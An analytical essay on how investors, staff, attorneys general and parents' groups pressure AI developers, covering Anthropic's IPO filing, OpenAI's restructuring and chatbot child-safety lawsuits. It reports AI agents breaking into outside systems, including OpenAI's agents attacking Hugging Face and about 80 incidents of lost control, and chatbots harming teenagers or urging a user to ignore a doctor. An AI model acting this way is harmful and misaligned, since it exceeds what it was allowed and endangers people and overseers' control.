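Listed companies must tell investors about the risks they face. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 pages in the filing of SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story, Anthropic warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that flaws passed from one model to the next could be "difficult to detect or remediate".

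Campaigners can quote these warnings, as the plaintiffs who want to freeze AI development already have. But companies write risk sections partly to protect themselves, since an investor warned of a danger will find it harder to sue when it happens. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing still downplays both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

Investors can also sue over false statements. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought the shares can sue over a materially false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to mislead. For later statements, they have to prove intent or recklessness. Fraud rules cover private share sales too, but a listing creates far more potential plaintiffs and a public price for calculating their losses.

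Suppose Anthropic falsely said that it had tested a model, and its shares fell 5 percent when the truth came out. At the offering price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, so shareholders would lose $55 billion on paper. Only some of them could claim damages, but even a small part of that loss would far exceed the $1 million maximum fine for violating SB 53. Vague promises are much harder to sue over. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei said on the day of the listing, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He also promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, but a shareholder would struggle to prove that he wasn't confident.

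Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law lets shareholders sue over that balance only if they own enough stock. The threshold at a private company is 2 percent, which at Anthropic would have cost about $22 billion at the offering price, but at a listed company $2 million of stock is enough. A well-funded advocacy group could afford that, though the law gives directors a lot of discretion and such a suit would be hard to win.

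Shareholder proposals will take longer. Someone who bought $25,000 of Anthropic's stock on the first day won't qualify to file one until November 2027.

### Why staff may have the most leverage

A developer can replace an investor much more easily than it can replace a leading researcher. Departures can also delay the next model, and Harris's reply to Johnston depends on this kind of harm. Anthropic lists failure to retain key staff among its risks.

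In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, and promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out AI weapons. The employees had a named target and a specific demand, and they got most of what they asked for. But the contract was small for Google, and in February 2025 the company dropped its rule against AI weapons.

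OpenAI's staff applied much more pressure in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. The employees used their leverage to restore a chief executive whom the board had accused of not being candid with it, rather than to advance safety.

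Even one resignation can attract attention. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were moving quickly and irresponsibly. Garfinkle writes that Altman was referring to the resulting outcry when he explained why OpenAI was delaying its listing. But OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face that summer, so Coxon's resignation can't have been the only reason for concern. When people resign over safety, they also leave fewer employees at the company who share their worries.

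### OpenAI's non-disparagement reversal

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose equity he estimated at about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI gave up the practice within a week of its exposure.

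Kelsey Piper of Vox reported OpenAI's exit terms on 17 May, days after two of the company's most senior safety researchers resigned. Critics wanted OpenAI to stop threatening people's equity and let former staff speak, but nobody ran an organised campaign with a deadline. On 18 May, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed by the provision, and that the company was already changing its exit papers. On 22 May, Vox published company documents signed by senior executives, including Altman. The next day, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms were mutual.

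OpenAI could concede without delaying a model or spending much money, and by Altman's account it gave up a power it had never used. Resisting could have seriously hurt retention and hiring, because current employees also had equity and job candidates could read about the terms. The agreements may also have exposed the company to legal trouble, since SEC rules prohibit companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations.

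The main damage to OpenAI came later, as former employees became freer to criticise it. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for much more than the freedom to criticise, including anonymous ways to report risks and protection from retaliation.

This is one of the clearer cases of outside pressure changing an AI developer's conduct. Altman said the company had already been working on the papers, but the release came six days after the first article, and no new law required it. Compliance was also unusually easy to check, because the people involved could confirm that OpenAI had released them. California's SB 53 later gave some staff who work on catastrophic risks a legal right to report those risks.

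### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for coordination on the pace of AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Judged by the number of signatures alone, the letter might look like a bigger victory than the one over non-disparagement agreements.

But the signatories addressed their demand to the US government, which made the letter closer to lobbying than to a corporate pressure campaign. By endorsing it, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that the government should act, which did not require either company to change its own conduct.

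Even a developer that cared only about money might have endorsed the letter, since a government rule would also slow its competitors. The endorsements are therefore decent evidence that the companies would accept a joint slowdown, or at least wanted to seem willing, but very weak evidence that either would slow down alone because its staff asked.

Mowshowitz sees the same distinction in Anthropic's October filing. He concludes that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but won't limit the pace of frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. The next month, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model without waiting for a joint agreement, so it was willing to do more alone than he expected.

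Staff could test their leverage more directly by asking their own employer for something it can do alone. For instance, Anthropic's employees could sign a letter asking the company to delay a particular model until an outside evaluator had finished testing, and saying they would stop working on the model if it refused. Signing such a letter would be much riskier, so fewer people would probably sign, but the company would have more reason to take each signature seriously.

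### The money tied to growth

Staff and investors could lose a lot of money if a developer slows down. Anthropic's seven co-founders each hold about 243 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. A 0.5 percent fall in the share price, about the average King found after boycott announcements, would cost each of them around $100 million. That gives campaigners some leverage, but a long pause could cost the founders far more.

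Ordinary employees face the same conflict on a smaller scale. The Tech Portal reports that non-founder employees could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day, while most existing holders have to keep the rest for up to 180 days. Suppose a hypothetical engineer with 100,000 shares sold 10,000 at $83. If a delay then lowered the price by 10 percent, the engineer's remaining shares would lose about $747,000 in value.

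The companies' plans also depend on growth. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic has enough cash to cover a bad year, but it can't meet these commitments for long without selling much more. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times its 2026 forecast.

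A stock market listing may eventually make staff less financially dependent on their company. Employees of a private company usually need its permission or help to sell their shares, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it even after they leave. Once the restrictions end in 2027, most of Anthropic's staff will be able to sell through an ordinary broker, and some will be rich enough to quit without worrying about their next job.

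## Attorneys general and the restructuring of OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit business that OpenAI set up in 2019 to raise money. Investors' profits were capped, in Microsoft's case at 100 times its initial investment. Investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap, which OpenAI couldn't offer without changing its legal structure. When OpenAI decided to make that change, campaigners took their objections to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could go to court to block the change.

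### Why two state officials had so much leverage

A charity has to use its assets for its stated purpose. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) points out that OpenAI's beneficiaries are everyone. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets or do business in his state, including those incorporated elsewhere.

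The attorneys general could hurt OpenAI without winning a lawsuit, because a slow review could make it miss deadlines tied to its funding. The $6.6 billion it raised in late 2024 would become debt if it didn't convert, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, could reduce its investment if OpenAI hadn't changed its structure by the end of that year.

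As an invented example, suppose a blocked restructuring would cost OpenAI $20 billion. Campaigners who raised the chance of an official objection from 10 to 20 percent would add $2 billion to the company's expected cost of resisting them. By contrast, the QuitGPT boycott had cost OpenAI about $48 million a year, based on the organisers' estimate of cancellations.

OpenAI was still the campaign's target, since it could have ended the dispute by dropping its restructuring plan. Unlike the letters against Grok, this campaign put pressure on the company through the attorneys general, whose agreement OpenAI needed.

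### From the first letter to the agreement

Public Citizen's *California AG Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status* dates from January 2024, before OpenAI had announced any plan to restructure. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI meant to convert. On 12 December, Meta, one of OpenAI's competitors, urged Bonta to stop the conversion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by The Markup (2025).

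OpenAI published its plan on 27 December. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own shares in the company but no longer control it.

On 9 April 2025 more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned Bonta to halt the plan, as the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025) reported. The San Francisco Foundation and the nonprofit LatinoProsperity led the coalition, which became known as EyesOnOpenAI. It wanted Bonta to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to independent nonprofits. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* quotes a coalition member who put those assets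 at over $300 billion. Investors valued the whole company at roughly that amount, including their own stakes, so the charity's share was presumably smaller.

The coalition had a good precedent in California, which in the 1990s let nonprofit health insurers become for-profit companies only if they preserved their charitable assets for the public. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes how those conversions created the California Endowment and other foundations, each with its own board, separate from the insurer that had produced the money.

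Not For Private Gain, a separate effort, sent an open letter to both attorneys general the same month. Its organisers included the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer and Encode's Nathan Calvin. They focused on keeping the nonprofit in charge of the business.

OpenAI conceded that point on 5 May, 26 days after the coalition's petition. Sam Altman told employees that the nonprofit would stay in control, and that the company had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. Fred Blackwell, chief executive of the San Francisco Foundation, responded that the announcement didn't address the nonprofit's independence from profit-seeking (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI says its nonprofit will remain in control of its for-profit business*, 2025).

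Not For Private Gain sent the attorneys general a second letter on 12 May. Three days later, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that it was complying with the law. It said that many of the petition's legal arguments, some of which Elon Musk was also making in court, "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

On 18 June The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, released the OpenAI Files. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises* (2025) says the investigation drew on over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. The investigation covered broken safety commitments, directors' conflicts of interest and the threats to departing employees' equity. The two groups wanted OpenAI to keep the profit caps and put its mission first. They published the files too late to affect the May decision, but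 four months before the final agreement.

OpenAI and Bonta signed that agreement on 27 October, and Jennings announced the next day that she wouldn't object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that OpenAI had made.

### What the campaigners asked for and what they got

| Issue | OpenAI's original plan | What campaigners wanted | Result in October 2025 |
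|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit gives it up | The nonprofit keeps it | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors |
| Board independence | No requirement | A nonprofit independent of the company | One director on the nonprofit's board only, and a second within a year |
| Safety committee | No stated role | Strong oversight of safety | A nonprofit committee can halt a model's release |
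| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about $30 billion | The full value of the charitable assets, in independent hands | 26 percent, or about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Profit caps | Not mentioned, and later removed | Keep them | Gone |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint directors. It can also dismiss them, but so can two-thirds of the shareholders, who may remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could use that power against directors they thought too cautious. The foundation's power to appoint directors doesn't depend on its 26 percent stake, so issuing more shares to investors won't end its control.

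The coalition had the least success in making the foundation independent of the company, because nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation contrasted the arrangement with the health-insurer deals, which had deliberately separated the charities from the companies.

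The biggest gain was on safety. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is below the company's own risk thresholds. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that this gave the committee a "pretty active role". But the September 2024 document that describes the committee's authority is unpublished, and OpenAI hasn't said publicly which decisions count as safety and security.

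It's harder to say who came out ahead financially. Under the caps, the nonprofit reportedly owned only about 2 percent of the business but would have received everything above the caps. The details of the caps are secret, so the following example assumes that they would have limited total payouts to the other owners and on the nonprofit's 2 percent stake to $1 trillion.

| Total paid to owners over OpenAI's lifetime | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's 26 percent |
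|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | About $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these figures, the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit unless OpenAI pays out more than about $1.3 trillion. The caps mattered most in the scenario they were meant to guard against, in which OpenAI became so rich that its owners would otherwise hold a large part of the economy.

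The foundation will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many, so outsiders can't tell how much of the loss this would make up. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it also gives the foundation's directors, who are supposed to be able to stop a dangerous release, a reason to hurry.

### How much the campaign caused

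The attorneys general clearly changed the outcome. OpenAI had planned to end nonprofit control and needed them not to object, and it dropped that part of the plan after talking to them. Jennings's office says OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by both attorneys general. Altman agrees but also credits civic leaders.

It's much less clear how far the campaigners changed what the attorneys general did. Jennings began her review six months before the coalition's petition and hired her own lawyers and the financial advisers Moelis & Company, so she didn't depend on activists to analyse the deal. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that he had been investigating for a year and a half, which puts the start in about April 2024, a few months after Public Citizen's letter. The letter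 may have prompted him, but OpenAI's structure had already drawn attention in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and then took him back.

The officials seem to have followed their own priorities on several points where they and the campaigners wanted different things. They didn't transfer the assets to independent charities or save the profit caps. Both officials pressed OpenAI about chatbots and children during the review, and the agreement commits the company to keep reducing risks to teenagers. Bonta also got OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California, which is the first term of the agreement.

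Musk may have unintentionally helped the campaigners. He sued OpenAI over its structure and tried to buy it. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit's board special powers to fend off his takeover. So three months before its announcement, OpenAI had a commercial reason to leave the nonprofit some control. Bonta asked the judge to remove him from Musk's lawsuit, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025).

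Investors' interests help explain which demands OpenAI accepted. It could give the nonprofit power over safety without reducing the profits promised to investors, but keeping the profit caps would have denied them much of what they wanted from the conversion. With its deadline approaching, OpenAI accepted the cheaper demands and refused the expensive one, as Johnston's rule predicts. SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment two months after the agreement.

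The campaign probably led to somewhat better terms than the officials would have negotiated alone. Not For Private Gain says the final terms address many of the concerns in its May letter, and former employees could explain what OpenAI had promised when it was a small laboratory. But the attorneys general would almost certainly have reviewed the deal anyway, so the case is much weaker evidence that pressure campaigns work than the students' victory over Russell Athletic. The leverage is also hard to reuse, because other leading developers, such as Anthropic and xAI, aren't controlled by a charity.

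### Has OpenAI kept the agreement?

Not For Private Gain (2026) checked the agreement's 20 main terms in early September 2026, about ten months after the restructuring.

| Verdict | Terms |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain, or not yet due | 3 |

The critics found no definite breach, but they could confirm full compliance with only a quarter of the terms. Many of the other terms concern private matters, such as directors' training or OpenAI's meetings with the attorneys general. The critics identified potential failures to meet three terms, which require OpenAI to put the mission first in safety decisions, give the foundation enough resources, and have a majority of independent directors.

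The best evidence that the safety committee does its job comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and that he'd had no pushback. He didn't publicly identify the models, and it isn't clear whether the delays came before or after the agreement.

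The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July tested the committee further. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident, but the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had dedicated staff.

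### Christiano's appointment and the report card

OpenAI still had to find a second director who would sit only on the foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and founder of the Alignment Research Center. The two finance executives OpenAI had added as directors in July joined both boards.

*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published around the agreement's first anniversary, acknowledged that the appointment met the requirement but called it the "bare minimum". The publisher appears to be the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, since the critics refer to its May 2026 letter to Bonta as their own. They suggested that OpenAI timed the appointment for publicity during the uproar over its safety practices. That may be true, but a well-known safety researcher is a substantial choice for a seat that OpenAI could have filled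 with almost anyone. The critics' stronger point is that nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board.

The report card also criticises OpenAI for removing safety from its mission. The Conversation's article reports that OpenAI's tax form for 2024 no longer said that it would build AI that "safely" benefits humanity. The change is revealing, but it probably doesn't break the agreement, which protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as compliant on this term.

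Concerns about the directors' business interests are harder to dismiss. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition asked Bonta to investigate the contract. Such a contract can still be good for OpenAI, but the agreement lets the company's board judge whether its own members are independent.

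When OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, announced the restructuring, he defended the close link between charity and company by arguing that the foundation would have more to spend on good works if the company succeeded. This answers complaints about money better than complaints about safety, because protecting safety may require the foundation to stop the company from making a profit. At Musk's trial, Taylor called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description worried the critics because the agreement gives the foundation the final say over safety.

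The OpenAI Foundation's grants are small so far relative to its assets. By September its stake was worth close to $200 billion, and it planned to spend at least $1 billion over a year. A private foundation would have to pay out 5 percent a year, or about $10 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity and has no minimum payout.

### What California can enforce

The California Attorney General's Office (2025) has published the full agreement, which gives Bonta several continuing powers:

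- The foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in its own special voting rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- He can hire experts to review any of these changes and send the foundation the bill.
- Senior company executives must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year.
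- The foundation must tell him in advance if it materially changes the safety committee's authority.
- He can take disputes over the agreement to San Francisco Superior Court.

The agreement doesn't let Bonta order OpenAI to halt a model, and it lists no fines. If the safety committee lets a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons, he can argue in court that the foundation's directors have failed in their duty to the charity. His promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, so he could try to reopen the deal if it hadn't. But a judge would find it much harder to undo a restructuring after investors have paid tens of billions of dollars than to block one beforehand.

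The coalition asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project. The timing makes sense because OpenAI again has something to lose from a delay. But a stock market listing alone doesn't require notice to Bonta. He gets 21 days' notice only if OpenAI also wants one of the changes on the list, such as weaker voting rights for the foundation.

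### The inquiries into the 2026 break-ins

State attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that a group of them had asked the company for information on a wide range of topics and that OpenAI was cooperating.

On 3 August fifteen attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to Altman about the attack. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it can show that it runs them safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The letter has most elements of a pressure campaign, including a threat of "decisive action". But the attorneys general could back that threat with subpoenas and with consumer-protection and privacy laws, and they could get Altman's attention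 without activists.

In September, Bonta opened his own investigation and joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI models, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, as part of a wider inquiry into whether AI companies put consumers at risk.

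In his November lawsuit, Bonta doesn't have to prove that OpenAI broke the 2025 agreement, because he sued under other laws. The agreement doesn't block the lawsuit either, since both sides kept all their rights in other cases. He named both the company and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants, and any penalty against the foundation would come out of the charitable assets he is supposed to protect.

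IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled.

Bonta sued even though California has a large financial stake in the AI industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out has some merit, because agents from other developers have also broken into outside systems. But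 the quarterly meetings under the 2025 agreement were supposed to give Bonta timely information about OpenAI's operations, and a year later he accused the company in court of withholding it.

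## Parents and child-safety groups against chatbot companies

The attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring also pressed it about teenagers who use ChatGPT. By then, bereaved parents had been suing chatbot companies for about a year, and child-safety groups had joined them. These campaigners could name the victims, and the harm was easy to understand, so their campaign should work if outside pressure can change what AI companies do.

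### Who made the demands

Character.AI runs an app on which people create and talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities, fictional characters and others. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had become deeply attached to its chatbots. Garcia alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards and didn't respond adequately when her son mentioned self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

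In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died in April 2026, have also sued OpenAI. They are seeking damages and want the company to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until someone independent has verified that it is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

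The advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative tested Character.AI together and called for it and similar companies to admit only verified adults. (Heat Initiative later joined the November 2026 suit to freeze AI development.) Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates films, games and apps for families, also tests chatbots but puts more of its effort into new laws. It wants companies to check users' ages and stop chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children.

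The adults-only demand is the most like those made in corporate pressure campaigns, because Character.AI could have met it on its own and everyone would have known what it had agreed to.

### Pressure and response

| Company | Date | Pressure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | October 2024 | Garcia sues | Adds safety measures, then a separate model for teenagers |
| Character.AI | September–October 2025 | The groups publish their test, and regulators and senators step in | Ends open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |
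| Character.AI | January 2026 | Five families' lawsuits | Settles all five |
| Character.AI | November–December 2026 | 42 attorneys general oppose the sale of users' data | Leaves under-18 accounts out of its bankruptcy sale |
| OpenAI | August 2025 | The Raines sue | Promises parental controls, and launches them on 29 September |
| OpenAI | October 2025–January 2026 | Common Sense Media proposes a ballot measure | Proposes a rival measure, then backs a joint one |
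| OpenAI | June–October 2026 | Nine attorneys general sue | Cases pending |
| Meta | August 2025 | Reuters reveals its chatbot guidelines | Deletes the worst passages and retrains its chatbots |
| Meta | January 2026 | New Mexico's child-safety trial approaches | Says it will suspend teenagers' access to AI characters |
| Meta | August 2026 | States' lawsuits over social media | Settles for $18 billion and limits minors' use of its apps |

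Character.AI made the largest of the early concessions. It first filtered what its chatbots said to teenagers, and later ended teenagers' open-ended conversations with them. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called these "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers.

OpenAI continued to allow teenage users. Its parental controls let a parent link accounts with a teenager, block ChatGPT at certain hours and turn off some features. OpenAI can also alert the parent if it sees signs that the teenager is in serious distress. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s after the Raine lawsuit, but relaxed some of its mental-health restrictions a month later.

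In court, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. It argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms of service, and that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The family's lawyer called this response disturbing, saying Adam had used the chatbot in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. A company can change its product after a lawsuit while still denying wrongdoing, so campaigners who care more about the change than an admission can still get what they want.

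On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that leaked internal guidelines at Meta had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said those passages were a mistake, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Two weeks later it said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or to have inappropriate romantic conversations with them. In October it announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to those characters until a new version was ready.

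### What the settlements left open

Character.AI settled Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. Google also settled, as did Character.AI's two founders, who now work at Google. The terms weren't available when the settlements became public, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Character.AI had to change its product.

Garcia had already won an important ruling in May 2025, when a federal judge let most of her case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for liability purposes and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. But the settlement meant no jury would decide whether Character.AI was responsible for her son's death. In the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026), Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, welcomed "some small measure of justice" for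 the families but warned against treating the settlement as an ending.

The cases against OpenAI have lasted longer. A California judge coordinated twelve of them in early 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that, of the eight described in the motion for coordination, five concerned deaths and two involved minors. The families were still in court in San Francisco late in the year, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

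Meta settled with the states for $18 billion over harm to young users of its social media, according to The Information's *Meta's Settlement Ends One Big Battle But the Wider Legal War Looms*. That is a little more than a month of Meta's 2025 revenue. The settlement came five months after verdicts in New Mexico and California, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026), found prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors. It is weak evidence about chatbot campaigns, but it suggests how much money states can get once juries have started to agree with them.

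### Adults posing as children

Adult researchers from ParentsTogether Action tested Character.AI by talking to 50 chatbots for 50 hours in total, using accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions, an average of one every four and a half minutes (ParentsTogether Action, 2025). Nearly 300 were sexual or romantic, according to Digital Watch's *Experts warn of sexual and drug risks to kids from AI chatbots*. Other chatbots suggested violence or drug use, and many claimed to be real people.

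The method is cheap, and readers can judge the transcripts without technical knowledge. It also counters the usual defence that a harmful conversation was a rare accident, since 50 hours is a tiny fraction of the time real children spent on the app.

The rate is harder to interpret because the researchers chose the chatbots, steered their side of the conversations and decided what counted as harmful. Researchers looking for harmful responses will find them faster than a child who wants help with a story. The 669 interactions show that Character.AI's safeguards for minors failed easily and often, but not how often an ordinary 13-year-old would encounter similar responses.

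Testers may also be breaking the companies' rules. Torney (2025), of Common Sense Media, told the US Senate in written answers that terms of service can prohibit the teenage personas his organisation uses, so a company could close the organisation's accounts partway through a test.

### Do the new safeguards work?

Repeating the 2025 test would reveal very little now that Character.AI has closed open-ended chat to minors, because a researcher using an account registered to a 14-year-old should be unable to start one. It is still unclear how many children gain access by lying about their age.

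In an invented example, 100,000 children want to use the app. Of these, 60,000 give their real age and the app turns them away. The other 40,000 claim to be adults, and the company's age checks catch 70 percent of them, leaving 12,000 children with full access. The company has excluded 88 percent of the children, which is an improvement, but a test that used only honestly registered accounts would show 100 percent. To detect the gap, testers would have to claim to be adults and then behave like children.

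OpenAI's controls had a similar gap. In October 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, got around them within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. The controls also do nothing for families that never link their accounts. OpenAI has since begun using software that estimates a user's age. If the software is accurate, it could help with both problems.

Mathias Habib died almost seven months after OpenAI launched its parental controls. His family alleges that ChatGPT knew he was 15, that he asked it about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that nobody alerted his parents. No court has tested these claims. If his parents hadn't linked an account to his, the system would have had no parent to alert, even if the controls worked as designed.

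Safeguards can also weaken during a conversation. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) describes a test of companion chatbots in which the characters at first discouraged the user from abruptly stopping medication. Two eventually drew up personal plans for coming off antidepressants, and one encouraged the user to disregard a doctor. The test didn't cover the under-18 rules, but it is a good reason for testers to hold long conversations, because a company could pass a test of single questions and still fail the people who use its product most.

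### Which pressure worked?

In the autumn of 2025, almost every kind of pressure arrived at once:

- On 25 August, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would answer for knowingly harming children.
- On 26 August, the Raines sued OpenAI.
- On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they protected children from companion chatbots.
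- On 16 September, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to the Senate.
- On 13 October, California's governor signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.
- On 28 October, senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chat for minors the next day.

Meta deleted its guidelines on romantic talk with children before the attorneys general or the FTC had reacted to them, so the reporters' questions must have been enough, though this was about the easiest concession a company could make. On the day the Raines sued, more than two weeks before the FTC's inquiry, OpenAI said it would introduce parental controls. It may already have been working on them, but the lawsuit and its publicity probably explain the timing of the announcement. The FTC may then have made it harder for OpenAI to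 delay the controls.

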